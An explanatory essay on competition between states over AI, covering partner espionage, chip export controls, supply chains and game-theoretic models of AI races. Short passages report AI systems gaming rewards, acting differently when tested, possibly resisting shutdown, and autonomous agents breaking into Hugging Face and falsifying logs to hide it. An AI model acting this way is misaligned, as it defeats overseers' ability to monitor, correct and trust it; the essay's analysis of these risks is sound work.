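# Competition between states for advantage in AI, spying between partners, and verifiable agreements

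## Background: states, partners and advantage in AI

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. In early June, two months after a ceasefire, Israeli officers were still working beside American ones at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. That month, according to Business Standard, US intelligence reports warned that Israeli agencies were eavesdropping on American officials, among them the chief negotiator with Iran. DW's *Is Israel spying on US?* (2026) noted that both governments denied it.

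States use espionage, the secret collection of information that others want to withhold, against partners as well as enemies. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives them another reason to spy. Governments want to lead in AI, or at least not fall behind, and much of what decides who leads is secret. Some of these governments have also begun to discuss limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI development, and a limit is of little use to a government that cannot check whether others comply.

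### Models, chips and the fear of falling behind

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. In June 2026, these included Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models in the Claude family made by the US company Anthropic.

Developers need compute, the processing power used to train and run such models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A company can buy compute without owning chips. Chinese firms, for instance, rent it in data centres outside China, and the US Commerce Department took steps against that practice on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

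Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Most customers of a company like Anthropic never hold the weights. They send questions to the company's servers and get answers back, so the company can cut off their access immediately. A thief who copied the weights could run the model on his own compute, and the company could not cut off his access.

Two ideas from the study of international relations explain why governments care so much about how they rank against other states. One is relative gains, meaning what one state gains compared with another. Suppose AI adds 2% a year to one country's output and 4% to another's. Both grow richer, but the first becomes poorer relative to the second, and it may count the result as a loss if it expects to face the second in a crisis some day.

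In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to be safer make another less safe and lead it to respond. Suppose a government trains a model to find flaws in software so that it can repair its own networks. The same model can find flaws in a neighbour's networks. The neighbour cannot tell what the model is for, so it trains one too. Neither planned an attack, but each now has more to fear. The dilemma is worse with AI than with tanks or aircraft because outsiders find it harder to judge a state's strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that even measurements of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same models and reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger.

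Competition becomes an AI race when each side speeds up development or accepts more risk because it fears the other will get ahead. The lead is the gap, in capability or time, between the most advanced developer and the next.

### What a lead gives a state

AI already gives states some military advantage. Mother Jones' *Trump blocks foreigners from using Anthropic's latest AI tech* (2026) reports that the US military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles before its first strikes on Iran. In cyber operations, better models help both attackers and defenders. Experts cited in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* thought that Mythos-class models could help malicious users carry out sophisticated attacks much faster, especially on banks and other sectors that run on old, complex software.

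Larger military claims concern systems that do not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues describe analysts who worry that a much more capable AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would cancel the adversary's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes, and that even a vastly superior AI would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack.

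The economic gain could be larger still, but it is harder to estimate. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Such forecasts are based on a feedback loop that the literature calls an intelligence explosion. AI systems already write much of the code used in AI research, and better systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to pass through procurement, factories and daily practice, each of which moves at its own pace.

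The value of a lead in AI depends on which view of progress is right. If progress stays gradual, a six-month lead resembles the temporary advantage a firm gets from a good product. If progress feeds on itself, six months might be enough to put the leader out of reach, and some writers think the first state to get there could dominate the rest. A further objection is that a rival who steals the results wipes out the lead, however fast it grew.

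A third gain is bargaining power over states that depend on foreign models and chips. For example, on Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic understood the reason to be a "jailbreak", a trick for getting round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities, but disputed that this justified the order. The order was of a new kind because, as LBC observed, US export controls had for years covered the chips and tools behind AI but not access to AI itself.

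The US gave its allies no special treatment. Britain and the European Union lobbied Washington for exemptions, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* cited reports that the administration would not act on Britain's request. The US lifted the controls on 30 June. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described models, chips and infrastructure as new tools of American influence, with partners judged by how much they help the US win.

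Using this kind of leverage weakens it, because it gives the dependent state a reason to end its dependence. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) urged European states to make mastery of their digital dependencies a priority. In Washington, Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* similarly argued that foreign governments already distrusted US technology, and that the cutoff strengthened their wish for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI that they control themselves. That is hard to achieve, because building a frontier model takes chips that very few places can make.

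### Who holds what at the end of 2026

Most frontier AI developers are American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, trail them. VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States keeps an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

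An American lead in AI belongs primarily to American companies, and the government cannot assume they will help it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist.

The chips come from a longer list of places. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all American, design most of those that matter for frontier AI. A factory then coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and prints the circuits onto it with extreme ultraviolet light. Finally, another plant packages the finished processor together with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. One country or one company dominates at nearly every step:

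- **Taiwan** makes the processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*.
- **The Netherlands** makes the printing machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography; a machine costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to an undated guide by MacroPolo.
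- **South Korea** makes most of the memory, through SK Hynix and Samsung. The American firm Micron is the third supplier.
- **Japan** supplies photoresists and wafers. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) puts its share at over 90%, but the page is unsigned, and the figure is best read as "nearly all" and no more exactly than that.

Memory has been a tighter constraint than processor wafers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the four American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so TSMC could shift capacity to them from other customers. But all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and large buyers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines.

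China has its own chip factories, but they are behind the world's most advanced. MacroPolo's guide puts SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, at the 7-nanometre generation, though SMIC may have advanced since. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind", but he was defending his government's chip restrictions, so his estimate is not neutral. At the time, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200. Bessent noted that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while building up a domestic supply.

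Beijing also has leverage through its exports of minerals that industry needs. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban; the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Everyone in this chain depends on the others. The United States has the best models but relies on Taiwan, which China claims, to make the chips for them. Rendall and colleagues list this dependence as one way an AI race could raise the danger of a war over Taiwan.

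### Partners, allies and rivals

A state's partners are the states it cooperates with through an alliance, intelligence sharing, trade in sensitive technology or a joint agreement. Allies are the closest partners. The Netherlands, for example, is a partner of the United States both as a member of NATO and as the home of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. A state's rival is the state it treats as its main competitor, as the United States treats China.

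But these words describe a relationship on a particular matter, and the same two states can have different relationships on different matters. The United States and China are the clearest example. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Within days Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent had already said, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that the two countries would compete for supremacy in AI and work together on its risks. The governments were also already setting up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

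Friendly states also mix cooperation with competition. Britain shares intelligence with the United States more closely than almost any other country does, but in June it still had to plead for access to an American AI model. The United States and Israel wanted different outcomes from the same war. Trump was seeking a settlement with Iran, while Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, wanted to keep weakening it. When partners' aims differ like this, each has a reason to find out what the other privately intends.

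### Why states might accept limits

A government might consider holding back despite the advantages of a lead, because some of the dangers of AI affect the leader too, or everyone.

The gravest risk is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for results, and a capable model often earns the reward in ways they did not want. The reward also shapes what a model does but does not show why, so a model that behaves well in training may not do so afterwards. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that knowingly broke rules to earn reward, and to others that can tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. They are concerned about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which might resist correction because being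 switched off would stop it from achieving almost any aim.

Nobody knows how likely this is. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it did not justify high confidence either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Fearon is more dismissive and asks how anyone can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be real even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. If they are right, the winner of a race to build such a system could be harmed along with everyone else, and an agreement would have to cover the development of the models themselves.

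Misuse is a different problem because the AI does what its user asks. The most common fears are attacks on infrastructure and help with making biological weapons. For this reason, Anthropic built Fable 5 to refuse questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. However, one country's safeguards only partly protect it if another country's developers release an equally capable model without them, or if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards.

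AI accidents can also cross borders. In July 2026, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs built on OpenAI's models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

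Australia is a US ally, and nobody there mistook the breach for an American attack. The same breach in a Chinese ministry might look like one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how either government would then convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

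## Why states race for the same reasons as firms

A government deciding how fast to develop AI has to weigh the advantages of a lead against dangers it would share with its rivals. A company in a technology race makes much the same calculation. It earns more when its own product improves and less when a competitor's does, and some kinds of failure would hurt the whole industry. Economists have modelled such races since the 1970s, at first as contests between firms for a patent, and some current models of an AI race build on that work. Other models replace the firms with countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, models a series of moves by the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

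### The same choice at two levels of risk

Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold back or race. Each starts with 10 points. A state that races alone gains a lead worth 4 points, and the other state loses 4. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also brings a risk of a disaster that would cost each state 20 points. One careless project is enough to cause it, so the risk is the same whether one state races or both do. At a risk of 10%, the expected cost to each state is 2 points. The payoffs are then as follows, with A's first in each pair:

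| Disaster risk 10% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 4 | 8, 8 |

State A does better by racing whatever state B does. If B holds back, A gets 12 points by racing instead of 10, and if B races, A gets 8 instead of 4. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 8 points each, although they would have got 10 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

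Now raise the risk of disaster to 30% and change nothing else. The expected cost of a race goes up to 6 points.

| Disaster risk 30% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

A now does best by holding back if B holds back, but still does best by racing if B races. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In this example, each state would hold back if it were more than two-thirds confident that the other would. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q to A and racing is worth 8q + 4(1 − q), and the two are equal at q = 2/3. Evidence about what the other side is doing can therefore change a state's best choice in a stag hunt, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against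 Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern when two firms choose their speed repeatedly. Racing can be sustained when risk is low, holding back when risk is high, and either one in between.

A higher risk of catastrophe gives a state no more reason to hold back once its rival is racing. At both levels of risk, A loses exactly 4 points by holding back while B races, because B's project creates the danger whatever A does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the general result that a catastrophe that would strike everyone cancels out when each side compares moving now with waiting. In standard investment theory, a firm should delay a costly project that may fail badly because waiting can let it avoid the loss, but a state cannot avoid a shared catastrophe by waiting while its rival continues.

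Writers disagree about which of the two games AI resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, arguing partly that people overestimate the prize and partly that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom, which is reasonable because the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows.

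The two governments may also disagree about those numbers. If A puts the risk at 30% and B puts it at 10%, B will race whatever A does, and A will race too once it realises this. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds a related result for players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which they are all in danger. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can persist.

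### How a narrow lead wears away safety

Real developers have more than two options, because they can cut some testing and keep the rest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race in which each side chooses how much safety to give up.

In their model, each side has a capability, c, which is its skill at building the AI. Each side then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a side down, so its score is c − s, and the side with the higher score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The loser's precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner's AI gets built.

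The winner of a successful race receives 1, and everyone receives 0 in a disaster. A side that loses to a rival whose AI works receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a side minds losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that e = 0.4 means a side considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At e = 1, it considers the two equally bad.

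Take two sides that know each other's capabilities, with the lead measured in c. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e) × s. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − lead and win, which is worth about s − lead. Overtaking pays if s − lead is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s being greater than lead/e. The leader can therefore afford precautions only up to that point, and it never needs more than complete safety:

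leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and lead/e

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The follower then gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by accepting defeat and about 0.3 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the follower would have got 0.48 by accepting defeat and about 0.6 by overtaking, so it would have cut its precautions and won.

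If e doubles to 0.8, the same lead supports a safety level of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. A smaller lead also raises the risk. At e = 0.4, a lead of 0.02 leaves a 95% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 or more removes the danger. A race is most dangerous when the competitors are nearly equal, because a leader who is far ahead can be careful and still win.

The model is too simple for its exact percentages to guide policy. It has only one round, and it assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally and that each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. It also leaves out sides so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to the other's victory, which would mean an e above 1.

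### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also compared sides with different amounts of knowledge. In their model, chance sets each side's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions. For two sides with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each side knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
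| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A side that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions improves that chance only slightly, and it makes the wins the side would have had anyway more dangerous. With these numbers the gain never outweighs the added risk, so both sides choose complete safety.

A side that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but it then wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes unlikely as µ grows. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close behind, even if both are very strong. The sides are strong and closely matched more often than they are both weak, so the race is more dangerous when capabilities are public.

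The ranking of the last two cases can change. If e and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 78% when each side knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public. The paper therefore suggests more sharing when enmity is low and skill matters little, and more secrecy in the opposite conditions, though secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. Complete ignorance is still the safest case in the model, with a 50% chance of disaster at these values, but a government cannot easily choose not to know how good its own laboratories are.

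### People in an experimental race

All of this assumes that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave a similar choice to people recruited online. They analysed the decisions of 338 participants, who played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technological race.

In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

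A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. This risk increased the more often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would affect what they did. The data supported neither prediction. The gap between 64% and 56% is also uncertain, because the researchers added the 10% group later and it had a different mix of nationalities. In regressions that adjusted for such differences, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

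The opponent's behaviour mattered more. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression, if the opponent had just chosen it.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, rests on weaker evidence. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with more risk-taking by those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe them as associations that may not be causal.

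We can learn something about imitation between governments from a game with a £2 prize, since people who see a competitor take a risk often take one too. We can't learn from it whether fear of a common catastrophe restrains a race, because a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner. The participants also decided alone, within two minutes, and saw their opponent's last move, position and accumulated risk on the screen. A government decides over months, through ministries that disagree with each other, and has to guess at most of this information about its rivals.

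### Does the number of competitors matter?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger fraction of its portion into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the firm's choice, as it does in the two payoff tables.

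Extra resources always speed up development. They also make systems safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can put resources into safety as well as speed, but they make systems more dangerous when it is above. A limit on compute could therefore make systems less safe in a race between a few developers, even if the same limit would help in a crowded one.

Polborn had reached nearly the opposite conclusion with his 2025 model, in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors and further players make everyone less reckless. This may be because each new player reduces everyone's chance of the prize while the threat to their survival stays the same. In the 2026 model, by contrast, a new firm takes a share of a fixed pool of resources. Armstrong and colleagues find that more sides always mean more danger when capabilities are public. With e and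 µ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two sides and 83% for five. But if each side knows only its own capability and µ is high enough, more sides can reduce the danger, because a weak side is then less likely to win.

The result that fewer competitors are safer is thus limited to particular conditions. It is also less useful for states than for firms, because a government can let two of its companies merge but has no such option for rival states like the United States and China.

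### Where the comparison with firms breaks down

A firm can more easily slow down if something also restrains its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm convincingly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bova and colleagues study one such commitment, a "windfall clause", in which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. This makes losing less bad, because the losers value some of what the winner gives away. Suppose the winner gives away half of the prize, and the losers value the donations as highly as a victory of their own. An enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as one of 0.4, and with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%.

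A court could enforce such a promise against a company, although Bova and colleagues warn that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the proceedings. No court can force a great power to comply. States can punish each other, but each has to judge for itself whether the other has cheated and whether punishment is worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could itself help countries make binding commitments, but nobody can rely on that yet.

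In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on how much compute each laboratory may use to make models more capable lengthens this period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

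The companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a second country that keeps racing. Even under the best common rule for the leading country's laboratories, the chance of catastrophe is then 57%, with foreign laboratories accounting for 33 of those percentage points. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the contrast between the two cases is more informative than any single figure.

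States also have more to lose than firms do, which makes their fear of falling behind much more dangerous. When a company goes bankrupt, its staff find other jobs, but a state that falls far behind may fear that a rival will dominate it for good. Rendall and colleagues argue that a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. They also suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

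In one respect, intelligence services make a race between states more dangerous. Companies learn about each other from product launches and job moves, but a company that steals secrets commits a crime. States have whole agencies for stealing secrets, which brings rivals closer to knowing each other's capabilities as well as their own. A close race is most dangerous when both sides have that knowledge.

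However, a state would bear far more of the harm from a disaster than a firm would. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Gan adds that a laboratory in a race counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and that even a rule that served all the laboratories' joint interests would ignore losses to everyone else. A government, by contrast, has to count deaths among its citizens. In the example with states A and B, a 10% risk of losing 20 points in a disaster produces a prisoner's dilemma. If a government values the same disaster at 60 points, the expected loss is 6 points, as in the table for a 30% risk, and the game becomes a stag hunt. But the government still doesn't count harm to the citizens of other countries.

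Armstrong and colleagues' e measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster, so it reflects both of these opposing pressures. Fear of domination raises e by making losing worse, while counting every citizen's life lowers it by making a disaster worse. For a company that would go bankrupt either way, e is close to 1. A government that would rather be second than see its population die has a lower e, and so has more reason to be careful than the company does. A government that regards subordination as a kind of death has no such reason. Whether a state is more or less reckless than a firm therefore depends a great deal on what its leaders believe about losing and about the size of the danger.

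Those beliefs also have to reach the companies that develop AI. Governments have authority over the laboratories in their countries, but do not always use it to control how fast those laboratories move. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes safety controls and audits but no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster.

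## What governments do to gain an advantage, and the dispute over racing

Leaving the speed of AI development to companies fits the US government's stated aim of winning the AI race. In *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Against racing to AGI* quotes this line, along with a 2024 proposal from a congressional commission on China for a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

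In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to slow, or "pace", AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also suggested they would support managing the pace, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

Trump refused to slow AI development. When Xi visited Washington in late September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he told a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

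### American chip controls

Since October 2022, the US government has tried to slow China's AI companies by restricting their access to advanced chips. It has changed the rules several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to much of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

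A year after the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department loosened the controls on China itself. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had previously presumed that it would refuse any licence to sell China a chip like Nvidia's H200. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered such applications case by case, under conditions set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

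The first condition limits a chip's performance. BIS multiplies the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The result must be below 21,000, and the H200 scores about 16,000. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must show that the exports won't delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave.

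The licence condition reflects a concern with relative gains, because it lets China have more compute only if the United States gets at least twice as many of the same chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had long argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. The change may matter less than either supporters or opponents of such sales expected. BIS predicted only about 100 extra licence applications a year, and by November, as Bessent noted, Chinese firms were ordering few H200s.

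Governments also use the controls to bargain. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Within weeks it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. In the same month as the BIS suspension, China suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States.

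### China's plans

China's government announced its ambitions earlier than the United States did. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But the Chinese plans put less weight on building the most capable model. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He was writing in a collection of essays from Tsinghua University by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

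Lu describes the American approach as concentrating money and compute on a few companies that develop more advanced models. China, he says, applies AI across the economy and builds the computing networks to support it. A January 2026 plan, for example, covers AI in manufacturing. He thinks the Chinese approach is more stable but takes more effort to coordinate and makes breakthroughs harder to predict.

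The difference is smaller in military affairs. Xi wants the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, as part of a modernisation due to be largely complete by 2035. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection, writes that China says it does not seek an AI arms race, but that neither country is willing to look weak. Each feels pressure to spend more when the other develops new systems. Qi warns that they could win the race and still end up less secure.

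China also wants to make its own chips. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target of 70% domestic supply for core components and materials by 2025. But the country still relies on foreign compute. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. His claim rests on his own research, which he posted on social media, but it is consistent with China's reliance on foreign compute.

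Beijing presents itself abroad as the champion of shared AI. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Open models appeal to governments that cannot afford American models or do not want to depend on them.

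In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see these offers as a way for Beijing to set the rules and damage American companies' business. They point to January 2025, when DeepSeek's release of a cheap open model helped cut Nvidia's market value by about $589 billion in a day. The offers can be generous to poorer countries and still serve China's interests.

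### Why partners compete too

The American cutoff of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave other governments a new reason to want their own AI, but many had begun pursuing it earlier. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That October Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors to South Korea's government and companies, partly for what the government calls "sovereign AI". Governments also have commercial motives for such projects, so not all of them reflect distrust of the United States.

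Owning a data centre gives a state only some of the independence it wants, because a foreign government can still block it from buying the next generation of chips. The United States also presses partners that hold other parts of the supply chain. In 2023, after American lobbying, the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, at a cost to their companies' sales in China.

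**The United Arab Emirates** wants to be a centre of AI computing, and it has the money and energy to build one. MGX, an Emirati investment company, is a partner in Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project announced in January 2025. The US government wanted Emirati investment and the UAE's help against Iran, but feared that chips sent to the Gulf could end up serving China.

On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into an export category meant for closer partners. It did so in recognition of the country's support for US security interests, according to its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the UAE had also committed to protect sensitive American technology. Freifeld, of Reuters, reported that two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, no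 longer needed licences for AI chips.

The UAE's access to chips is still restricted. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that the licensing requirements remain and that only recipients BIS has approved by name can use the exceptions. The UAE has accepted American supervision in return for chips. It can own the buildings and the processors inside them, but the US government still decides which companies may receive more chips.

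**Malaysia** had a different problem, because its data centres had become useful to China. After the 2022 controls, data centres in Southeast Asia rented more and more compute to Chinese companies. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that used facilities in Malaysia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

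In early November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. On 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a much stricter rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses the covered chips to give companies from China and certain other countries compute above a threshold equal to about 750 H100s or H200s. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the new licences for the five countries if they report what they do.

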